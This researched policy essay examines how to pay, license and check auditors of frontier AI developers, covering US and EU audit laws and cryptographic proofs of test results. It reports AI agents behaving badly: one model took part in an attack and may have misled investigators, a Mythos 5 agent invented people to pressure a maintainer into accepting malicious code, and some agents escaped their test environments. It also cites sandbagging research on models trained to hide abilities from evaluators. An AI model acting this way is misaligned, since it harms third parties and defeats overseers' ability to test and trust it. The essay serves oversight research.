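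The payments for a correct "violation" and a correct "no violation" have to differ. Suppose a regulator plants a violation in one case out of ten, and a careful audit costs the auditor 1. If every correct answer earned 2, the auditor could say "no violation" every time without looking and earn 1.8 on average. A careful audit would leave only 1 after its cost, so the auditor would not bother. Rahman's contract would pay about 1.11 for a correct "no violation" and 10 for a correct "violation". An auditor who always gave the same answer without looking would then earn 1 on average, the same as a careful auditor after costs. Raising both payments slightly makes careful work the best choice. If the regulator planted only one violation in 100 cases, the larger payment would have to be about 100, which may be more than the regulator can afford.

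Organisations already use similar tests. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and US government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. Rahman also mentions companies that pay people to check images online and slip in some whose quality they already know.

An AI regulator could add a doctored transcript to a set of logs, or send auditors a model it had trained to have a harmless hidden skill. But it would have to change Ann's rule for cases it had not planted, because under that rule Bob would lose his pay for reporting the truth if a thief emptied the till on a night when Ann took nothing. A regulator does not know in advance which real models are dangerous, so it should score auditors only on cases with known answers and pay a flat fee for the rest. If one case in five had a known answer, the payments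 for those cases would have to be five times as large to have the same effect as scoring every case.

Rahman acknowledges that his contract is vulnerable to collusion, since anyone who knows about the planted violation can warn the monitor. In AI, the developer's staff would probably have to help insert a false transcript into their own logs, and a developer that wanted a lenient auditor would have a strong reason to warn the auditor. A regulator could avoid this problem by using its own model, but an auditor used to working in a developer's offices would notice that the model wasn't the developer's.

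### Pay that the developer cannot guess

Ortner and Chassang try to make collusion harder. In their model, an auditor who hides evidence risks losing its wage if the regulator finds out. A higher wage makes the auditor more expensive to bribe but costs the regulator more. They show that the regulator can save money by varying the wage at random and telling only the auditor what it is.

Suppose a developer gains 100 by releasing a dangerous model but pays a penalty of 200 if the auditor reports the danger. The regulator detects half of all false reports and takes away the auditor's bonus when it does. If the bonus is 200, an auditor who lies expects to lose 100, so the developer would have to offer a bribe larger than its gain from the release. This prevents bribery, but the regulator has to promise 200 to every auditor.

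Now suppose it promises 200 to half of the auditors and nothing to the rest, and no developer knows which kind it has. A tiny bribe succeeds only with the auditors who have no bonus. Half the time the developer gains 100, and the other half the auditor reports the developer, which loses 100 overall. A bribe large enough for every auditor uses up the whole gain. Neither offer gives the developer an expected profit, although the average bonus has fallen from 200 to 100. With the best possible spread of bonuses, the average falls to about 61.

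Police in New York once did something similar by posing as electrical inspectors and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer tell which inspectors were safe to bribe.

Random pay can also backfire. Auditors already differ in how much they dislike taking a bribe, and the developer cannot see this either. Ortner and Chassang find that if strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance across the relevant range, the regulator does better by paying every auditor the same. If weak reluctance is more common, random pay still helps. A regulator would find it hard to tell which case applied, even from the total number of reported violations, because that number can rise when developers break the rules more often or when auditors hide less.

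They suggest comparing auditors who are paid different amounts during the same period. If auditors at some pay levels report more violations than others in otherwise similar cases, shifting a little of the budget towards those levels will reduce violations. This takes many auditors and many cases, which AI regulators do not have. The method also fails if auditors can prove to a developer what they earn, which a non-profit that publishes its accounts might find hard to avoid. In addition, the developer can offer auditors something other than money, such as early access to its next model.

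### Rewarding auditors when they find nothing

Tirole's analysis suggests paying auditors for the evidence they hand over. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, show why such a reward can fail if companies adjust to the quality of their auditor. In their model, auditors choose whether to invest in good testing tools. A good auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies and a poor one catches none. The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones, but the companies can. In the important cases, companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

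Investing in good auditing costs an auditor 1. If the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught, a good auditor deters its client from unsafe behaviour, so it earns no bounty and loses its investment. Under the alternative, which Bova et al. call a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every auditor 1.2 in advance and takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

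| Auditor's payoff when companies are safe only under a good auditor | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment in advance, returned after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

In simulations where 50 auditors and 50 companies copied whoever did better, bounties left auditors without good tools and companies unsafe. Payment in advance led many auditors to invest in them, though some became complacent once companies were behaving well. The effect was weaker with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number of leading developers. Bova et al. warn that bounties could tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided both problems with bounties, because an auditor could earn the top rate at a clean plant.

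Payment in advance has drawbacks. If a product poses little risk, good auditors may slow down companies that society would prefer to move faster. Auditors may also refuse to join a scheme in which they lose their fee for missing one violation.

The larger difficulty is that the government has to find the violations that auditors missed, which Bova et al. say requires monitoring AI companies independently. If it finds only one miss in ten, a poor auditor with an unsafe client keeps 1.08 of its 1.2 on average, while a good auditor earns 0.2, so nobody invests. The payment would have to exceed 10 to reverse this. Secretly planting violations would make the scheme cheaper, because the regulator would already know what the auditor should have found.

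## Audit rules and technical proof proposed for AI companies

No US law in force in December 2026 requires an AI developer to hire an outside auditor. Developers choose which evaluators to invite and negotiate with them over access, time and what the evaluators may publish. Lawmakers have proposed changing some of this, and computer scientists have proposed ways to prove a test result without relying on anyone's word.

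### How outside evaluation works now

Most published outside evaluations come from government institutes such as the UK's AISI, universities and specialist organisations such as METR. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research is one of the few with a known cost. It used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Because there were more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its answers were deliberately misleading. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process its confidential logs.

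Evaluators also have to consider whether AI companies will invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Saurous's account is first-hand and from a named evaluator, unlike Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's similar one.

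Even a candid evaluation may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings of significant risk in identifiable models or developers, its researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments took up 40 (19 per cent) of a slightly larger set of 211 findings in policy documents, but only one case led to binding action.

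The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding, because a response counted only if the company publicly credited the evaluation. A company that fixed the problem quietly, as its lawyers might prefer, would be counted with those that did nothing. The low response rate may also explain why the pressure on evaluators has stayed "soft", since a developer has little reason to fight a finding that has no consequences for it. If new rules attach consequences to audits, developers will have more reason to influence what auditors write.

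### What an auditor takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade an audit by how much the auditor has to accept from the company.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best of current practice |
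| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with material deception ruled out | Nothing that could hide material deception | Not yet feasible |

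In the fictional practice network case, an auditor at the first level might read the logs of the 40 attempts and accept the company's word that there were no others. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the testers and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. But the company would still decide which records to produce, and the auditor could not request minutes of a meeting they didn't know about.

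An auditor at the highest level could not accept the company's own list of its models and tests. It would need independent evidence of what the company's computers had been doing, because the company could otherwise run an alarming test on machines the auditor never saw. It would also need to examine model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other secrets without creating a new way to steal them. Brundage and colleagues say the obstacles are organisational as well as technical. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on both, and the leading companies to host early trials of AAL-3.

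The proposed access rules draw on practices in other industries. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Because a model can change within days, auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse once those conditions no longer applied.

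They do not settle on a way to pay auditors, but propose several interim protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditors and developers would wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The public would have to judge the motives of one more party. But the new body would not need any developer to invite it back, so it would be well placed to run random backchecks like those that worked in Gujarat.

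### Who would choose, pay and license the auditor

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. From 2029, according to Mondaq, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors cannot review their own earlier work, or assign staff who were responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. They also cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, so an auditor who had only a week and no access to logs would have to disclose that. Because the law covers only compliance audits, an evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a weapon, without judging whether the developer obeyed the law, may not need to register.

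SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. A much stronger early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final version, an audit is merely relevant in a lawsuit over harm the model caused. Amendments in August also removed a state commission and a duty to write minimum safety standards, changes that the software industry group BSA welcomed. A developer that expects a bad audit therefore loses little by not having one, unless customers or courts come to treat a missing audit as a warning.

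On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and convened four experts to suggest stronger laws. In November, the experts recommended that the state set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under their proposal, the state would license IVOs and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or skill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the IVOs would give the state their findings without redactions.

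The experts also ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself, which is the closest of the US proposals described here to the Gujarat reform. Companies would apparently still pay the fees, and a surcharge on those fees would help fund public computing. The surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive when there are already too few of them. None of this is law, but Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

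Illinois has gone further than California in requiring independent audits. From 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will make large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each company will publish the report after making its own redactions, and state agencies will also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text, so regulators may know little more about an audit than the public does.

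The most detailed proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in July that puts developers in two tiers. The lower tier starts at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. These companies would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The upper tier starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. Companies in this tier would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

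| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state registers auditors and may designate some as IVOs |
| California experts' recommendations | Possibly the state | The developer | The state |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody, but the law sets rules on independence and experience |
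| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | The developer | The developer | Nobody, but the bill sets rules on independence and competence |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The US Commerce Department |

The FRONTIER Act would fix several weaknesses of current audits. An IVO could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and would report any limits on its access. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which California's public reports omit.

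But the developer would still choose the IVO, and the bill sets no minimum length for the contract. Unless the department's regulations add one, a developer that disliked a report could hire another licensed IVO for the next. The bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits, so the main risk for a lenient IVO is losing its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately controlled. Suppose its licence is worth $50 million, and honestly reporting a problem would lose it a client worth $5 million. Hiding the problem loses money on average only if the government has more than a one-in-ten chance of discovering it and revoking the licence.

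That discovery may be difficult because, under the bill, risk is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. A lenient IVO would be hard to tell from an optimistic one. The department could order a fresh assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which is in effect a backcheck. The bill sets no frequency for these assessments, so they have the same weakness as any check that a regulator makes only when it seems worthwhile.

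The Massachusetts Senate has approved a provision that would require large developers to hire outside evaluators every four months to test their models for catastrophic risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators would have to examine what a model can do, whereas an Illinois auditor could give a good report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. The provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill that negotiators from both chambers have discussed since July, and the House version has no similar requirement. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the bill expires if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

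Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provision, while Google and OpenAI oppose it. OpenAI told legislators to copy Illinois instead and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). Anthropic's own federal proposal, a draft bill it circulated in Congress that leaked in October, is weaker in some ways. Evaluators would need no licence, so the government could not remove a lenient one from the market. Removal is the main penalty the FRONTIER Act relies on. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

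Since June, the EU has had a scientific panel of 60 specialists who can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, which can lead to an investigation. The EU, not AI developers, appoints the specialists. The panel's role is limited to issuing alerts, so someone else still has to examine the logs.

### Whether mandatory audits would become formalities

Industry groups object that lawmakers are requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, told Illinois legislators that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. Google makes a similar complaint about Massachusetts. Both have an interest in the argument, but others with less at stake accept much of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously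 hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

The risk is greatest when an audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises. If one developer promises to test every model with attack tools and misses one in ten, while another promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and does nothing more, the second could receive the cleaner audit. Companies can also benefit from vague wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework meant what critics thought it did, and an auditor hired by OpenAI would have had a reason to accept the company's interpretation.

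This argument is stronger against audits that check only compliance than against auditing in general. Standards are unlikely to appear before anyone needs them, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. An auditor can also report facts, such as three successes in 40 attempts, while experts still disagree about the right threshold.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs picked and paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient, and that the law should instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it pays for the damage if it overlooks a danger. It may even care more about safety than the developer does. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street gains more from protecting all the houses than any one homeowner would.

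The insurer risks its own capital only up to the policy limit. If the law required $1 billion of cover and an attack did $20 billion of damage, the insurer would bear a twentieth of the harm. In the earlier inspection game, a regulator that bore that share of the harm never found a check worth its cost. An insurer might also collect premiums for many years before a rare catastrophe showed that it had priced the risk badly, and by then the managers who sold the policy could have left.

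CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly learned to price the risk without verifying how customers controlled it. Mandatory insurance would therefore give insurers a reason to check and increase demand for audits, but it would not remove the need for them. An insurer that found a problem could raise the premium and tell nobody, so a public duty to report would have to come from another law.

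### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography lets outsiders check some claims without trusting an auditor or seeing the developer's secrets. The main tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test scores.

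The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight. It does the same for the test questions. It then runs the test. Software translates every step of the calculation into equations and uses them to produce a short proof that the fingerprinted model got the stated score on the fingerprinted questions. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one is practically impossible. The public sees neither the model nor the questions, but the developer must see the questions to run the test.

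The proof takes far longer to produce than the answer. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, though the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. If each of the 40 attempts on the practice network involved 500 calls to a model of that size, and each call took 15 minutes to prove, one machine would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The leading models are much larger, and an agent's calls can be much longer.

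An auditor could save time by asking for proofs of only some calls. The developer would first publish fingerprints of all 20,000, and the auditor would then choose 100 at random, which would take 25 hours to prove. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the calls, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But the developer might need to falsify only one call to make a successful attack look like a failure, and a sample of 100 would include that call in only one of every 200 audits on average.

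Secure hardware is much faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip takes fingerprints of the program, the model and the test, then signs a statement that this program produced this result from those inputs. The developer can load the model and the auditor can load the questions, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* and used it to run standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for large models.

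Hardware-based proof requires readers to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. Anyone with those keys can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which may protect a customer renting a machine from a distant cloud company but gives little protection when the developer under audit owns the server. The audit would be safer on machines in somebody else's building, if the developer agreed to send its model there.

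### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties a score to a stated calculation, so it prevents a developer from falsely reporting 40 failures. It does not show whether the calculation was worth doing. A developer that gave the model no tools and a short time limit could still prove that the model failed all 40 attempts. The proof could include the tools and the time limit, so that a specialist could notice the problem. But no proof can establish that a determined attacker would not have tried harder, or that the testers thought of the right threat.

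A developer can also choose to prove only the results it likes. The model in the fictional case would fail all 40 attempts by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so a developer that repeated the whole set 20 times would have a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one set with no successes. It could then publish a genuine proof of that set alone. Companies have already chosen among results in less serious settings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on a popular ranking of chatbots before it released Llama 4. To prevent such selection, the developer would have to register the test in advance, or the secure hardware would have to keep a public count of every run.

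The fingerprint raises a similar problem. It shows which model took the test, but customers need to know that they are using the same one. A chip could also sign a statement of which model a released product is running, but the product would have to run on suitable hardware. For models that never leave the company, outsiders would have nothing to compare the fingerprint with. They would need the independent records of computing that AAL-4 also seems to require.

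Proofs are therefore most useful for confirming a score, which was already the easiest part of an audit. They let readers do this even if the developer would never show them its logs, and they prevent the auditor from changing the score. That would free experts to spend their time judging whether the test was any good.

### Developers who adapt to the audit

A developer that knows what an auditor can see may change its behaviour only in those areas. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem for employees who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others.

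Suppose a developer has 100 staff-days to spend on reducing the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the expected harm from each is 1,000 divided by the days spent on it. If the developer divides the time equally, the expected harm is 20 from each, or 40 in total. An audit that covers only cyberattacks might lead the developer to spend 80 days on them and 20 on biological weapons. The audit report would then accurately show an improvement, with the expected harm from cyberattacks falling from 20 to 12.5, but the expected harm from biological weapons would rise to 50 and the total to 62.5.

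A developer could also change the model so that it does badly only in the test. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. The models still did well on harmless tests. An auditor who could only send questions to such a model would see a low score for dangerous knowledge, and a cryptographic proof of that score would be valid, because the model did give those answers. The experiment shows that a developer could do this but isn't evidence that any developer has.

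Choosing an auditor's questions more carefully may not help much. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, studied online platforms that must answer an auditor's questions consistently but can change how their models treat everyone else. They proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random. The result is about measures such as whether a system treats two groups equally, so it does not apply directly to dangerous abilities. But large language models are very flexible, and an auditor looking for a rare ability needs something better than random questions.

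Deeper access lets an auditor use more methods. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* that training a model on a few good demonstrations of a task was often enough to restore an ability hidden behind a password. An auditor can only use this method with permission to train the model, which few outside evaluators have. The FRONTIER Act's right of access to "systems" might include this permission, but its clause on IVOs' access does not mention training.

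If an IVO reports every six months on dates the developer knows, the developer can also postpone a risky experiment until the day after a visit. Random dates would make this harder, as random inspections did in the earlier models. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO must report within seven days when a favourable finding no longer holds would also make it harder, provided that the IVO has some way to notice the change between visits.

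Keeping an audit's methods secret also makes it harder for developers to adapt to the audit, but leaves the public less able to judge the auditor. An auditor could reveal a method after using it, or publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan beforehand and the plan itself once the model is no longer in use. The developer could not prepare for that test, and specialists could later check whether the auditor had made a serious attempt to test the model.

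## Regulators and the public as readers of reports

An auditor's report usually goes to a regulator, which decides whether to act on it and how much to tell the public. Regulators can be biased too, because officials care about their jobs, their budgets and the goodwill of ministers as well as about getting the right answer. Most of the examples so far left this out and treated the regulator as wanting only the right answer. The public reads the report last and has the least money and expertise to check it.

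### Why a regulator might soften or exaggerate a danger

Suppose an official would lose 20 points of reputation for clearing a dangerous model but only 1 for refusing a safe one, because few people miss a product they never saw. The official does best to refuse any model with more than about a 5 per cent chance (1 in 21) of being dangerous. If ministers want the country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, the official might also lose 20 points for refusing a safe model, and the cut-off would rise to 50 per cent. In both cases the official has a reason to write a summary that makes the decision look obvious, by exaggerating the danger in the first case and playing it down in the second.

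Budgets can also give regulators a stake in how dangerous AI appears. An agency asking for more money gains if legislators think the danger is growing, while an agency funded by the industry gains if people trust AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the second kind. The regulator in the model receives funding of 4 whenever a user adopts an AI system. Enforcing the rules costs it 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. The regulator receives the funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only loses it money. Developers end up building unsafe systems, and larger fines do not help because nobody imposes them.

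One remedy is to reward the regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5 and every user adopts AI, the regulator gains from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. The regulator may therefore stop enforcing once enough developers behave safely, and start again when developers relapse.

Another remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so that a regulator that fails to enforce the rules loses its funding. If all developers are safe and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing when more than one in eight users adopt on this condition. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator does not gain, because the funding is only 4. Users must also be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is difficult if the regulator works in secret.

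A regulator may also lack the staff to contradict a company. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI therefore has much the same reason as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

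The same few experts also move between government and industry. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined the state office that receives developers' filings, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it leniently. These moves are not evidence of bias, though, and California gains from hiring someone who knows the subject.

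Governments could leave more of the oversight to private auditors. Bova et al. find that when nobody knows how risky a technology is, auditors with the right incentives are much better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without needless delay. Governments would still need their own monitoring to catch what the auditors miss.

Officials may also keep quiet for fear of causing alarm. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital computers, it is reasonable to warn the hospitals before telling the press. But an official who only wanted to avoid bad publicity would give the same reason for the delay.

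### When confidentiality helps

As with auditors, developers may tell a regulator more in confidence, but a regulator that nobody is watching may do less about what it hears. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have 100 worrying results. If filings are confidential, developers report 80 and the regulator acts on half of those, or 40. If filings are public, developers describe only 50 clearly enough to be useful, but public pressure makes the regulator act on 90 per cent of them, or 45. In this example, confidentiality would lead to action on more results only if the regulator acted on more than 56 per cent of confidential reports.

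California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally and keeps them confidential, even from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill, SB 53, would have made developers disclose such assessments publicly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, along with one for independent audits from 2030, in which an auditor might have read the assessments on the public's behalf.

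Incident reports get slightly more publicity, through the anonymised yearly totals that start in 2027. A total of six incidents would not show whether they came from one developer or six. Under the bill, the office must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. If an outsider reported an incident that the developer had not, the office could therefore ignore the report, and the yearly total would not show the incident.

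The office could publish how many confidential summaries it received and how many led it to ask the developer a question. These counts would show whether anybody was reading the summaries, without revealing anything about any model.

### The White House framework for testing models

On 2 June 2026 an executive order gave the US administration 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It does not plan to publish the framework, and the order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*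 (2026).

The public knows some of the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anybody can download. The government can access a covered model for up to 30 days before release.

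The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. The order classifies the process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that this secrecy may be partly unavoidable. If the tasks were published, developers could train for them more easily, and attackers could learn which methods the government takes seriously. Developers also will not hand over an unreleased model unless they know officials will protect it.

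None of this explains why the rest of the framework is secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision not to release it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, agrees that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He has the better argument, because developers need the definition to know whether the framework applies to them, and an attacker would learn little from it.

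Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the meeting might have to decide without a briefing whether to take part. Nolan (2026) reported on their complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

Londoño also warns that people may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and political motives when it objects to one. The government had already objected in June, before the framework existed, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before making them available again. Without published criteria, an outsider could not tell whether officials had found a serious danger, overreacted or treated one company more harshly than its rivals.

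Government silence is just as hard to interpret. If officials say nothing when a new model comes out, the model may have passed the review, failed it or never gone through it. A public list of the models reviewed, with dates, would at least show whether the model was reviewed, without revealing any of the test.

### A government institute reports on its own test

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such actions in ten of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused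 the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The report's figures let readers compare the two models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. Publishing these numbers could annoy two companies whose cooperation the institute needs.

AISI also had something to gain, because alarming behaviour by a model shows why a country needs an institute to look for it, as the report says. The report's admissions of AISI's mistakes are therefore better evidence of candour than its account of the model's behaviour. AISI had left internet access open because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no system for watching the test as it ran, so agents misbehaved for up to three days before general security monitoring raised an alert. In some runs, an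 error in the instructions also led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules.

The incident might not have stayed secret anyway. The malicious code was on a public website and a maintainer had already challenged it, although the agent had disguised the source of some of its traffic. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which is a sensible precaution when an institute is investigating itself.

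On 23 October AISI published a second report, on why Mythos 5 had attacked. The first had left open whether the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, an explanation that would have been more comforting for both AISI and Anthropic. When the researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

### The European Commission's questions

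OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reported four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act.

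The Commission has responded to the companies' disclosures by asking for more information. But the answers go to the Commission, and outsiders cannot tell whether the months between the incidents and a formal investigation reflect legal doubts, careful work or reluctance to confront American companies. If the Commission announces an investigation, the public will at least know that a case is open and can ask about its outcome.

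### Who checks on the public's behalf

Few members of the public can check a system card, and those who tried would gain only a slightly better-informed choice of chatbot. Most people therefore depend on journalists, watchdog groups and researchers, and tend to be too trusting when a company leaves something out. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Hatheway cites, found that 54 per cent of respondents were wary of AI. Such general wariness gives developers little reason to be candid, because it applies to them whether or not they disclose.

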